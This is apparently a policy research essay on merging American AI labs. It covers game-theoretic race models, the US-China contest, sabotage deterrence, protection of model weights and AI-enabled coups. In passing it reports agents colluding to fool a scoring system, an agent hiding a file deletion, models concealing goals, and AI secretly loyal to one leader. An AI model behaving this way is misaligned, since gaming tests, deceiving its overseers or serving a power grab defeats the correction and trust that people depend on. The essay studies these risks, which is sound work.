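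These results would matter less if the teams shared no records, but separation can fail. Faisal reports that in the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the scoring system. Teams that all used the same model would also share its blind spots, so a project that wanted independent teams might have to train more than one model from scratch and give up some of the savings from merging. The human teams would also share a boss, who could overrule or disband a team that kept finding problems, which a company's chief executive cannot do to a rival.

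## What models of the race between labs say about merging them

A lab's chance of making a fatal mistake depends partly on how long it is willing to test an AI model while rivals catch up. A merger could therefore make the remaining labs more careful as well as reducing their number. Several researchers have modeled this effect mathematically. In most of their models, having fewer labs reduces racing, but in the most detailed one, most of the benefit comes only when the last two rivals merge.

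### A race won by skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that started this line of work. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

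Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when *se*/µ = 1/*n*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then:

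1 − µ/(*en*)

The formula holds when µ is less than *en*. If µ is larger, skill matters so much that teams gain too little from skimping on safety, so they take full precautions.

With µ and *e* both equal to 1, four teams have a 75% chance of disaster and two teams have a 50% chance. Halving the enmity between four teams would also lower the risk to 50%, because only the product of *e* and *n* matters. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and suggest joint projects as a way to reduce enmity.

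In this model, a lone team has no competitors to beat, so it would take full precautions and never cause a disaster. That is too optimistic, since a real lab without competitors might still skimp on precautions to save money or because it underestimates the danger.

More teams can also be safer if each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. But with µ = 1, the risk is 56% for two teams and 72% for five. So adding teams reduces the risk only when skill counts for far more than cutting corners, and the race is fairly safe in that case anyway.

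In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows both. The risk is highest in the last case because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

### Labs that can watch each other

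Unlike real labs, the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain why coordination is so hard.

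In one model, two firms advance at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises profits, but it also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. A monopolist stops when the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the extra risk. Two competing firms always go at least that far. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is also a limit to how far they go, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

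In this model, two firms that can watch each other stop exactly where a monopolist would if each firm's percentage gain in profit from further progress does not depend on how advanced its rival is. Merging them would then not change how far the technology goes. But if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. The benefit of a merger depends heavily on how well the labs could observe each other without one.

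In a later model by the same economists, firms can speed up, slow down and restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms always race when the risk is low enough, and that permanent racing is not an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. In between, both racing and restraint are possible, so each firm's expectations about the other matter. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

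These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information because the models describe different situations. If a lab makes only one decision, knowing that a rival is close encourages it to skimp on safety, but over a longer race the same knowledge lets each lab reward the other's restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models states racing for a dangerous military technology, also finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. AI labs train one model after another, so the longer race probably describes them better, at least until takeoff becomes too fast for anyone to respond.

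### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their money and compute between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A merger has the opposite effect, provided it leaves the total pool the same size.

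In the model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them. If there are more, they expect to lose by reaching it but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose a lab values its own safe win at 10, a rival's safe win at 0, and a catastrophe at −20, whoever causes it. If the winner's AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to the lab, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a rival's win at the same risk is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8 to it, so the lab keeps racing.

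Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a race like this stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability that would take. A merger could also stop the race. In the example, a lab without rivals would stop because it would get zero by stopping and −2 by continuing.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but can make it safer when there are fewer, presumably because firms that expect to benefit from AGI want to survive to do so. A government that limits compute while there are many labs might therefore do better to lift the limit after they merge. Dziuda recommends combining the two policies, so that fewer labs compete and each has room to work on both safety and capabilities.

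The model also gives a reason to add a developer. A government project committed to safety could reach AGI more safely than private firms would, and could make those firms more cautious too. According to the school's account, when one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down. A government would have to make that commitment believable, which would be difficult for a project meant to win a race, like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed.

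### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the benefit of having fewer labs. Gan models a takeoff that starts when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

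Gan measures danger as a hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophes occur if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month means about an 11% chance of a catastrophe over a year. More capable models are more hazardous, but safety research makes every later model less hazardous. In the baseline scenario, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at each level of capability. Slowing down gives labs time to learn, but it also means living longer with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month".

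A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs. *r* is the discount rate, the share of a reward's value that a lab loses for each month of delay. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps a lab win a commercial prize, such as market leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead by about 2.5.

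Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. At the end of a successful takeoff, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. With *N* labs, π is therefore 3/(3 + *N*), which is 0.6 for two labs, 0.5 for three and about 0.43 for four.

The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because a lab that delays alone bears the full loss from its delay but slows only its own models. With three labs, it removes a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, so the delay has to be three times as valuable. The second term accounts for the delay also improving rivals' chances of winning the prize.

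Two labs therefore require 5.0% a month (2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6), three require about 8.3% (3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5), and four require about 10.6% (4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7). The higher this hurdle, the faster the labs go.

| Labs | Hazard a month's delay must save | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
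| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. No lab gains or loses ground on another, so competition for the prize no longer matters, and slowing down removes the whole hazard instead of one lab's part. This leaves only the discount rate in the formula.

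A single lab would have the same hurdle, because when *N* is 1 the second term disappears and the first is just *r*. In this model, one lab would therefore choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule and have the same 6% risk.

Going from four labs to three lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. Going from five to four doesn't change the risk, because in both cases the labs put every chip they can into research. If this is roughly right, merging two of the three leading American labs would still leave a better-than-even chance of catastrophe.

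These figures do not include the benefit of having fewer labs that could make independent mistakes. Gan assumes the same total hazard at a given speed for any number of labs, to isolate the effect of incentives. In another version, each lab adds its own fixed hazard. Each lab may then slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates.

### How far to trust the numbers

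The 75% risk for three labs, the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by AI Futures. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on research. The model therefore produces only the comparisons with other numbers of labs and with a common rule, and these also depend on the assumed values.

Gan also tries a 25% risk for three racing labs, which matches one forecasting group's estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The common rule lowers that to 3.8%, which is still a large reduction, but of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the research share that Gan assumes, so the model stops working as intended. The exact numbers are therefore not very informative for readers who think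 catastrophe is that unlikely, although Gan finds the same general pattern for takeoffs of several lengths.

How much a head start helps a lab win the prize affects the risk about as much as the number of labs does. If a head start were half as useful, three labs would have a 49% risk, slightly less than two labs have in the baseline. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk with three labs would be 12%. Forethought's proposal to make the leading lab sell access to models close to its best might reduce risk partly by making a head start less useful, since customers would have less reason to choose the lab that got there first.

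The prize explains only part of the race. If each lab counted the whole hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33% even with the prize unchanged. The prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so whichever one Gan removes first seems to account for more of the race. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the baseline, and for 44% in the lower-risk case.

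### One cautious lab, or no secrets

If only one of the three labs slowed to the common-rule pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The overall risk would fall from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A lab that cut its research share to 5% would get a similarly small part of the benefit, with an overall risk of 65%. Voluntary promises to slow down would not last in this model because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord that leading labs signed in September 2026 does not limit speed.

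Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will slow down in response to one lab's caution. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*. This threshold is zero with two labs, so the condition is always met. It rises to 3*B* with three labs and 8*B* with four. A partial merger that leaves two labs might therefore have a benefit that the table does not show, because each lab could more easily get the other to slow down.

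Gan's other way to end the race leaves every lab in place but has each one publish its capability research as soon as it is done. No lab could get ahead, so racing for the prize would be pointless. Each lab's discoveries would also advance everyone's models, so any lab that added to the danger would face all of it. The labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone having to set a limit.

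This helps explain why AI Futures can want both public research and more developers. But the result holds only if labs publish every discovery immediately, since labs that published late or withheld some discoveries could get ahead again. Published discoveries would also reach foreign competitors. The hazard in Gan's model covers only misaligned AI, so the model also leaves out criminals and careless developers who might use the research.

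### What a merged lab would do with its freedom

In Gan's model, each lab's compute does not depend on the number of labs. Reducing three labs to two is therefore more like closing one and switching off its chips than merging two. Forethought expects pooling compute to speed up development.

Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much pooling compute could speed up progress. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, so tripling it would raise the pace by about 73%. If three labs pooled their chips and still spent half on capability research, an 18-month takeoff would last about 12 and a half months. A merged lab could instead put fewer chips into research and go as slowly as it liked, but pooling would make it easier to go fast if its leaders wanted to. Pooling might also help safety, but Gan's model does not capture this because its safety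 research does not improve with total compute.

The 6% risk also depends on the single lab spending almost none of its compute on capability research and taking nearly six years to do what racing labs do in 18 months. If it could delay by no more than 12 months, perhaps because of a foreign rival, the lowest risk it could reach would be 47%, only slightly below the 53% for two racing labs.

Impatient owners would have a similar effect. Gan uses a discount rate of 3% a year. The hazard curve does not depend on who owns the lab, so the same calculations show what a single lab would do at a higher rate. At 9% a year it would accept a 12% risk, and at 33% a year it would accept a 33% risk. A public project might be more patient than private investors, unless politicians wanted results before the next election.

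A merged lab might also ignore much of the harm it could do to others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. If customers gained as much from the product as a monopolist earned, the monopolist would have to pay for half of any harm for its choice to match society's. If it then paid for only a tenth, it would release too early even without competitors. Extinction would hurt the owners too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but their losses would be a tiny part of everyone's.

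In the same model, competitors can also be too cautious, because each may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Rushed releases are more likely when going first brings a large advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar. Frontier labs use similar methods, which is a reason to expect more rushing than waiting. In the model, though, a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which would not be true of AI that had escaped control.

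The race models also omit the risk that someone might misuse a merged lab's power. In Gan's model, the risk would be 6% whether a merger put all frontier AI in one person's hands or under strong public oversight. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but the catastrophe in their model comes from unsafe AGI. The models can therefore support the first adviser's claim that a merger would reduce racing, but they can't be used to assess the second adviser's objection.

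### Racing between teams in one project

The calculation for a single lab also assumes that the lab is one decision-maker, but Forethought warns that its teams may race each other. They might compete for chips, promotions, or the chance to build the next flagship model. These prizes would be smaller than leading the industry, but a team that found a problem in its own model could still fall behind the others by reporting it.

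Even weak competition between teams inside a merged lab could raise the risk substantially. If three teams set their own pace and competed only a tenth as strongly as Gan's three labs, the hurdle would be 3 × 0.25% + 0.75% = 1.5% a month, six times the hurdle for a unified lab. By Gan's figures, the risk would be between 12% and 33%. That is still much lower than for three racing labs, but at least twice the 6% expected from a merger.

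Unlike a regulator, a project's director can order all the teams to slow down and can move chips away from any that refuse. That makes internal racing easier to stop, if the director wants to. But the director may not know when to stop it, because teams that want approval for their own models have reason to play down the dangers.

### Competition on safety

In all these models, safety slows a lab down or costs it money. But Forethought thinks competition may also lead rival labs to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

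In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses a point of its score for each point of safety. If customers preferred safer AI strongly enough to restore half of that loss, a team would gain only half as much by skimping on safety, and the chance of disaster with four teams would fall from 75% to 50%. Merging the four teams into two, without that preference, would have the same effect.

Customers will reward some kinds of safety more than others. A company whose AI agent deletes a shared file and hides the deletion has good reason to try another developer, and tests like Gray Swan's help it choose. But customers may never notice that a model has hidden goals if it behaves well until it is powerful enough to act on them. They also have little reason to pay extra for protection that benefits everyone, including people who buy from a less careful lab. Competition therefore probably improves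 everyday reliability more than it helps prevent a takeover, although some of the same methods may help with both.

Forethought expects that merging labs into a single project would remove their incentives to compete on safety and to prove that their AI serves society and not just its developers. A regulator could require the project to publish its safety tests, but if the results were bad, customers could not switch to a competitor. Forethought does not know whether competition on safety outweighs the pressure to cut corners.

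## How a single project changes the contest with foreign rivals

Merging America's AI labs would still leave China's labs as competitors. Forethought thinks the intensity of this contest depends mainly on how far ahead America is, because a country with a large lead has less reason to rush. If a merged project pooled its members' chips and pulled further ahead, it could use that lead to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought considers safety work particularly valuable.

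The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of that lead to get safety right.

Suppose American labs would reach the dangerous stage in 18 months and Chinese labs in 25. If merging cut the American time by a third, the project would get there in 12 months, and its lead would grow from seven months to 13. The Chinese labs would still get there in month 25, so the merger would not add any time overall. It would let the project move six months from the safer stages to the dangerous one.

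### How far behind China is

The seven months in this example is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months for models whose weights anyone can download. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

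A gap of a few percent in test scores between American and Chinese AI models can take months to close. Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the estimated time lag also depends on which models are compared. Labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Comparing it with the American model just above it in performance gives a shorter lag than comparing it with the one just below.

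Under any of these estimates, a merged project would have little time. In Gan's model, a lone lab still faced a 47% risk of catastrophe after a 12-month delay, so the risk would be higher with a seven-month delay.

The gap might change if American labs slowed down, though. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, they would also slow down without new ones to copy, and a pause could last longer than seven months. If most of their progress is homegrown, they would continue at the same speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. American labs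 could restrict it without merging.

### How China might respond

The hopeful argument assumes that China carries on as before. If China also merged its labs and cut its time by a third, it would reach the dangerous stage in about 17 months instead of 25. The American lead would then be less than five months, shorter than it was before either country merged its labs. Forethought adds that China might be better at centralising than the United States. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

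Pooling American AI projects might not speed up American progress. On LessWrong, one critic of Forethought's note expected centralisation to slow progress massively, and cited nuclear fusion. The critic said that a faction that wanted to build one very large reactor won most of the government funding for decades, and research on other designs suffered. Another commenter replied that the materials and electronics fusion needed didn't exist in the 1960s, so the difficulty of fusion may have caused the centralisation. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample to the claim that centralisation slows progress, because it had almost no existing programmes to merge.

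A slow project would give more time to make AI safe, but it would be bad for anyone relying on a lead over China, unless China slowed down as well.

The project might not use its lead to pause. Its director would have the authority to do so, but Forethought expects pausing to be politically harder if the government created the project to beat China. Its leaders would have to explain why they were giving up the advantage they had asked the country to pay for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would want to pause at all, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

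### RAND's model of two countries

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse when two countries would choose to race. In their model, both countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

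The country that is first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse or war.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so a country gains by accelerating if:

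(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the rival is accelerating, the country incurs *c* either way, so it always gains by accelerating too. When the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 30%. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, before subtracting *c*.

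| Shared cost *c* | Neither accelerates | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 66 for the accelerating country, 34 for the other | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 46 for the accelerating country, 14 for the other | 30 each |

At a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. At a cost of 30, neither country wants to accelerate if it trusts the other to hold back, but without that trust, both will. Abraham and colleagues conclude that in the second case, each country needs ways to verify that the other is holding back.

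The model doesn't include companies, so a merger can matter only by changing these numbers. Suppose both countries had single projects, and an all-out national effort reduced a careful rival's chance of winning from 30% to 10%. The gain from accelerating would rise to 0.4 × 80 = 32, which is more than 30, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Consolidation could therefore end the race within each country but make restraint between them harder. It might also help restraint, because a government with one project could more easily keep a promise to go slowly, and its rival would have only one project to inspect.

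Abraham and colleagues also model countries that each choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. For restraint to be worthwhile with a 10% chance of arrival per round, careful development would have to yield at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating. With a 50% chance, it would have to yield at least 6 more. Countries may therefore find it hardest to hold back when AGI is close, which is when a merged project is supposed to use its lead.

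The result depends heavily on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. If a second reckless project added enough danger, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a similar dilemma but dispute the payoffs. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. They cut the score for a two-way race from 2 to 1 because racing makes catastrophe more likely. For instance, if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next.

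They also cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. A country might need to be many steps ahead of its rival, and the rival can catch up by distilling or stealing its models. Racing alone then scores no better than mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always the best choice.

This conclusion depends on racing alone scoring the same as both sides holding back. If racing alone scored 3.1 instead of 3, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of the scores matters, but supporters of racing would dispute that ranking. Even with the revised scores, a country whose rival is certain to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether it should race in that case, and reply that no rival is certain to race regardless of what the other side does.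 Starting a race could persuade China that it had to join in.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, argued in October 2026 that China still does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. This is only moderately reassuring, since a secret programme would leave few public signs. But if they are right, an American project founded to beat China to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing.

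Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race, the United States could lose or provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner's plan has to avoid all three. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, then either accept American safety rules or be disarmed with tolerable losses. Rendall and colleagues would rather the United States shared safety research, which helps every country because none benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

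### Sabotage as deterrence

A country that fell behind could also attack its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this threat to prevent a race. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, others would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try.

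Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could buy time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. Deterrence also requires both sides to believe the threat and judge each other's progress correctly. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly thought a dangerous training run was under way there.

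Better protection against theft could also make a military attack on a single project more likely. If hackers and saboteurs could not get in, a rival could stop the project only with missiles. If there were several less secure labs instead, a rival would have to disable all of them, but it could probably do so without bombing anything.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over research that still looks harmless. They think war becomes more plausible if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very fast. Merging every lab into a national project to win the race would probably make that side's intentions look worse.

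### Protecting the model weights

Theft could erase a lead as quickly as bombing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which a developer at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

A merger would remove some security weaknesses. Three labs have three security systems, and a thief needs to find a flaw in only one. Other weaknesses grow with the total size of the labs, because every employee might leak secrets and every building needs guarding. One of the note's authors gave the example of three labs with 100 staff each. Merging them without hiring anyone would create one lab with 300 people and one security system, which should be easier to protect. But a government trying to beat China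 might expand the project to 1,000 people, which could make it easier to penetrate than the three separate labs.

A critic on LessWrong used made-up odds to argue for a single project. If thieves have an independent 50% chance of success against each of three labs, the chance of at least one theft is 88%. The critic allowed that thieves might put less effort into each lab and lowered the odds to 33% per lab, but the chance of at least one theft was still 70%, compared with 50% for a single project. Each lab's risk would have to be about 21% for three labs to be as safe as the single project.

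This treats a theft from any lab as equally bad, which is roughly true only if the labs' models are equally capable. If one lab is well ahead, its security matters far more than the others'. The critic recognised this, and argued that labs must be similarly capable anyway to check one another's power.

Another critic objected that several labs would be only as secure as the weakest one. The authors replied that every lab need only be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. One author expected the American government to be able to provide level 4 security, and perhaps level 5, to between two and five projects. The government could also require companies to reach that standard themselves, although inspectors might find compliance hard to check.

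The remaining dispute was over how hard China would try to steal the model. One critic argued that the comparison should be between equally capable models, which are equally worth stealing whoever built them, so a single project would be safer because it would be better protected. An author answered that if the American government put everything into one project, China would have more reason to think that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate. China would then try harder to steal the same model, and might start before the project had finished building its defences. The critic found this plausible but noted that a government might also centralise for safety, which would send China a different message. The author agreed, but thought centralising to beat China much more likely.

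Forethought therefore expects a single project to do more to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China. Better security would deter most thieves, but China has the skill to overcome it and the strongest motive to try.

One author, having become more worried about racing, later wrote that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. Two would still be harder to protect than one. If each project starts with the critic's 50% risk of theft, both would need to cut that risk to about 29% for the pair to be as secure as a single project at 50%.

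## How a single project makes a seizure of power easier

Better security would not stop the people in charge of a single project from using its models to seize power, though it might protect those models from thieves. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power in a country has needed help from many people. AI could replace most of them, and merging projects into one would leave fewer people able to intervene.

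### Why coups need so many people

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two kinds of coup in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. In a military coup, officers take control suddenly by force. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on their power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

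A military coup can succeed with only a small part of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and so support whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce victory, or gather the generals, tell them everyone has agreed to the coup, and see if anyone objects. A tenth of the army could be enough even if the rest privately oppose the coup, as long as each of them believes everyone else supports it.

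Still, a tenth of an army of a million is 100,000 people, and any of them could refuse to take part or reveal the plot. The new rulers also need the rest of the country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. A head of state attempting an executive coup needs civil servants and political allies, and so must offer them a cause they can believe in and avoid seizing power too openly.

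A leader with AI that could do all these people's jobs would not have to persuade them. Forethought's report on coups estimates how big an AI workforce could be. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as the average American worker, so together they could do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people. Roughly 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

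The estimate assumes that AI can match human experts, and replacing soldiers would also require much better robots than armies have today. But a plotter would not need AI to do every job, because each job it took over would leave fewer people who could refuse to take part.

Forethought worries that leaders could seize power using AI that openly obeys them, AI that is secretly loyal to them, or sole access to the most capable AI. In an earlier note on a single Western project, Forethought explains that a merger would concentrate power because the project would have no Western rivals, people outside it would have worse access to advanced AI, and it would be closer to the US government. How much this would help someone seize power depends on who they are and which method they use.

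### AI that openly obeys one leader

A leader could end up with an obedient AI workforce without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy military robots during a crisis. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, so their designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, some of the robots would carry out illegal orders.

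The designers may also find it hard to say what the robots should do in a constitutional crisis, when courts and officials may disagree about which orders are legal. A robot might not know enough about the situation to judge, or someone might lie to it. The army would not want a robot that refused every doubtful order.

A president who controlled such an army would not need secrecy or better AI than everyone else. Davidson told AXRP that the president could ignore one legal limit after another and send robots to clear the streets if people protested. He thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids it.

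If there were several labs, the army could buy AI from more than one. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. A president would then need both companies to accept his terms, or need to get around one of them.

Competition between labs can also help a president get AI without safeguards. After the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that when one company refuses, another will probably take its place. Davidson also thinks a few competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse if the president demanded such AI. A single project would be in a stronger position.

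A single project might not refuse to help a president seize power. Forethought points out that a president has limited time, so if there were fewer projects, each would probably have closer ties to the government. A president who could not keep track of five companies might work with one director every week, and might have chosen that director. But a president already has authority over the army, so consolidation probably makes less difference to a president's power grab than to one by the head of a lab, who has no legal claim to command soldiers.

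### Secret loyalties

The head of a lab could not openly demand the army's obedience, so secretly loyal AI would be more useful to him. Forethought's main worry is that such a loyalty could eventually spread from one lab to the government and the army, because AI systems will do more and more of the work of building their successors.

Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in 2025 Forethought believed it would still be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier as AI improves, though methods of detection will improve too.

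A merger would make an AI's secret loyalties harder to detect. A rival lab has experts and AI systems that can examine another lab's models, and it has a commercial reason to expose anything suspicious. If there were only one project, outside auditors would have to examine its models with weaker AI. The project could use its own AI for the audit, but that AI might have the same secret loyalty.

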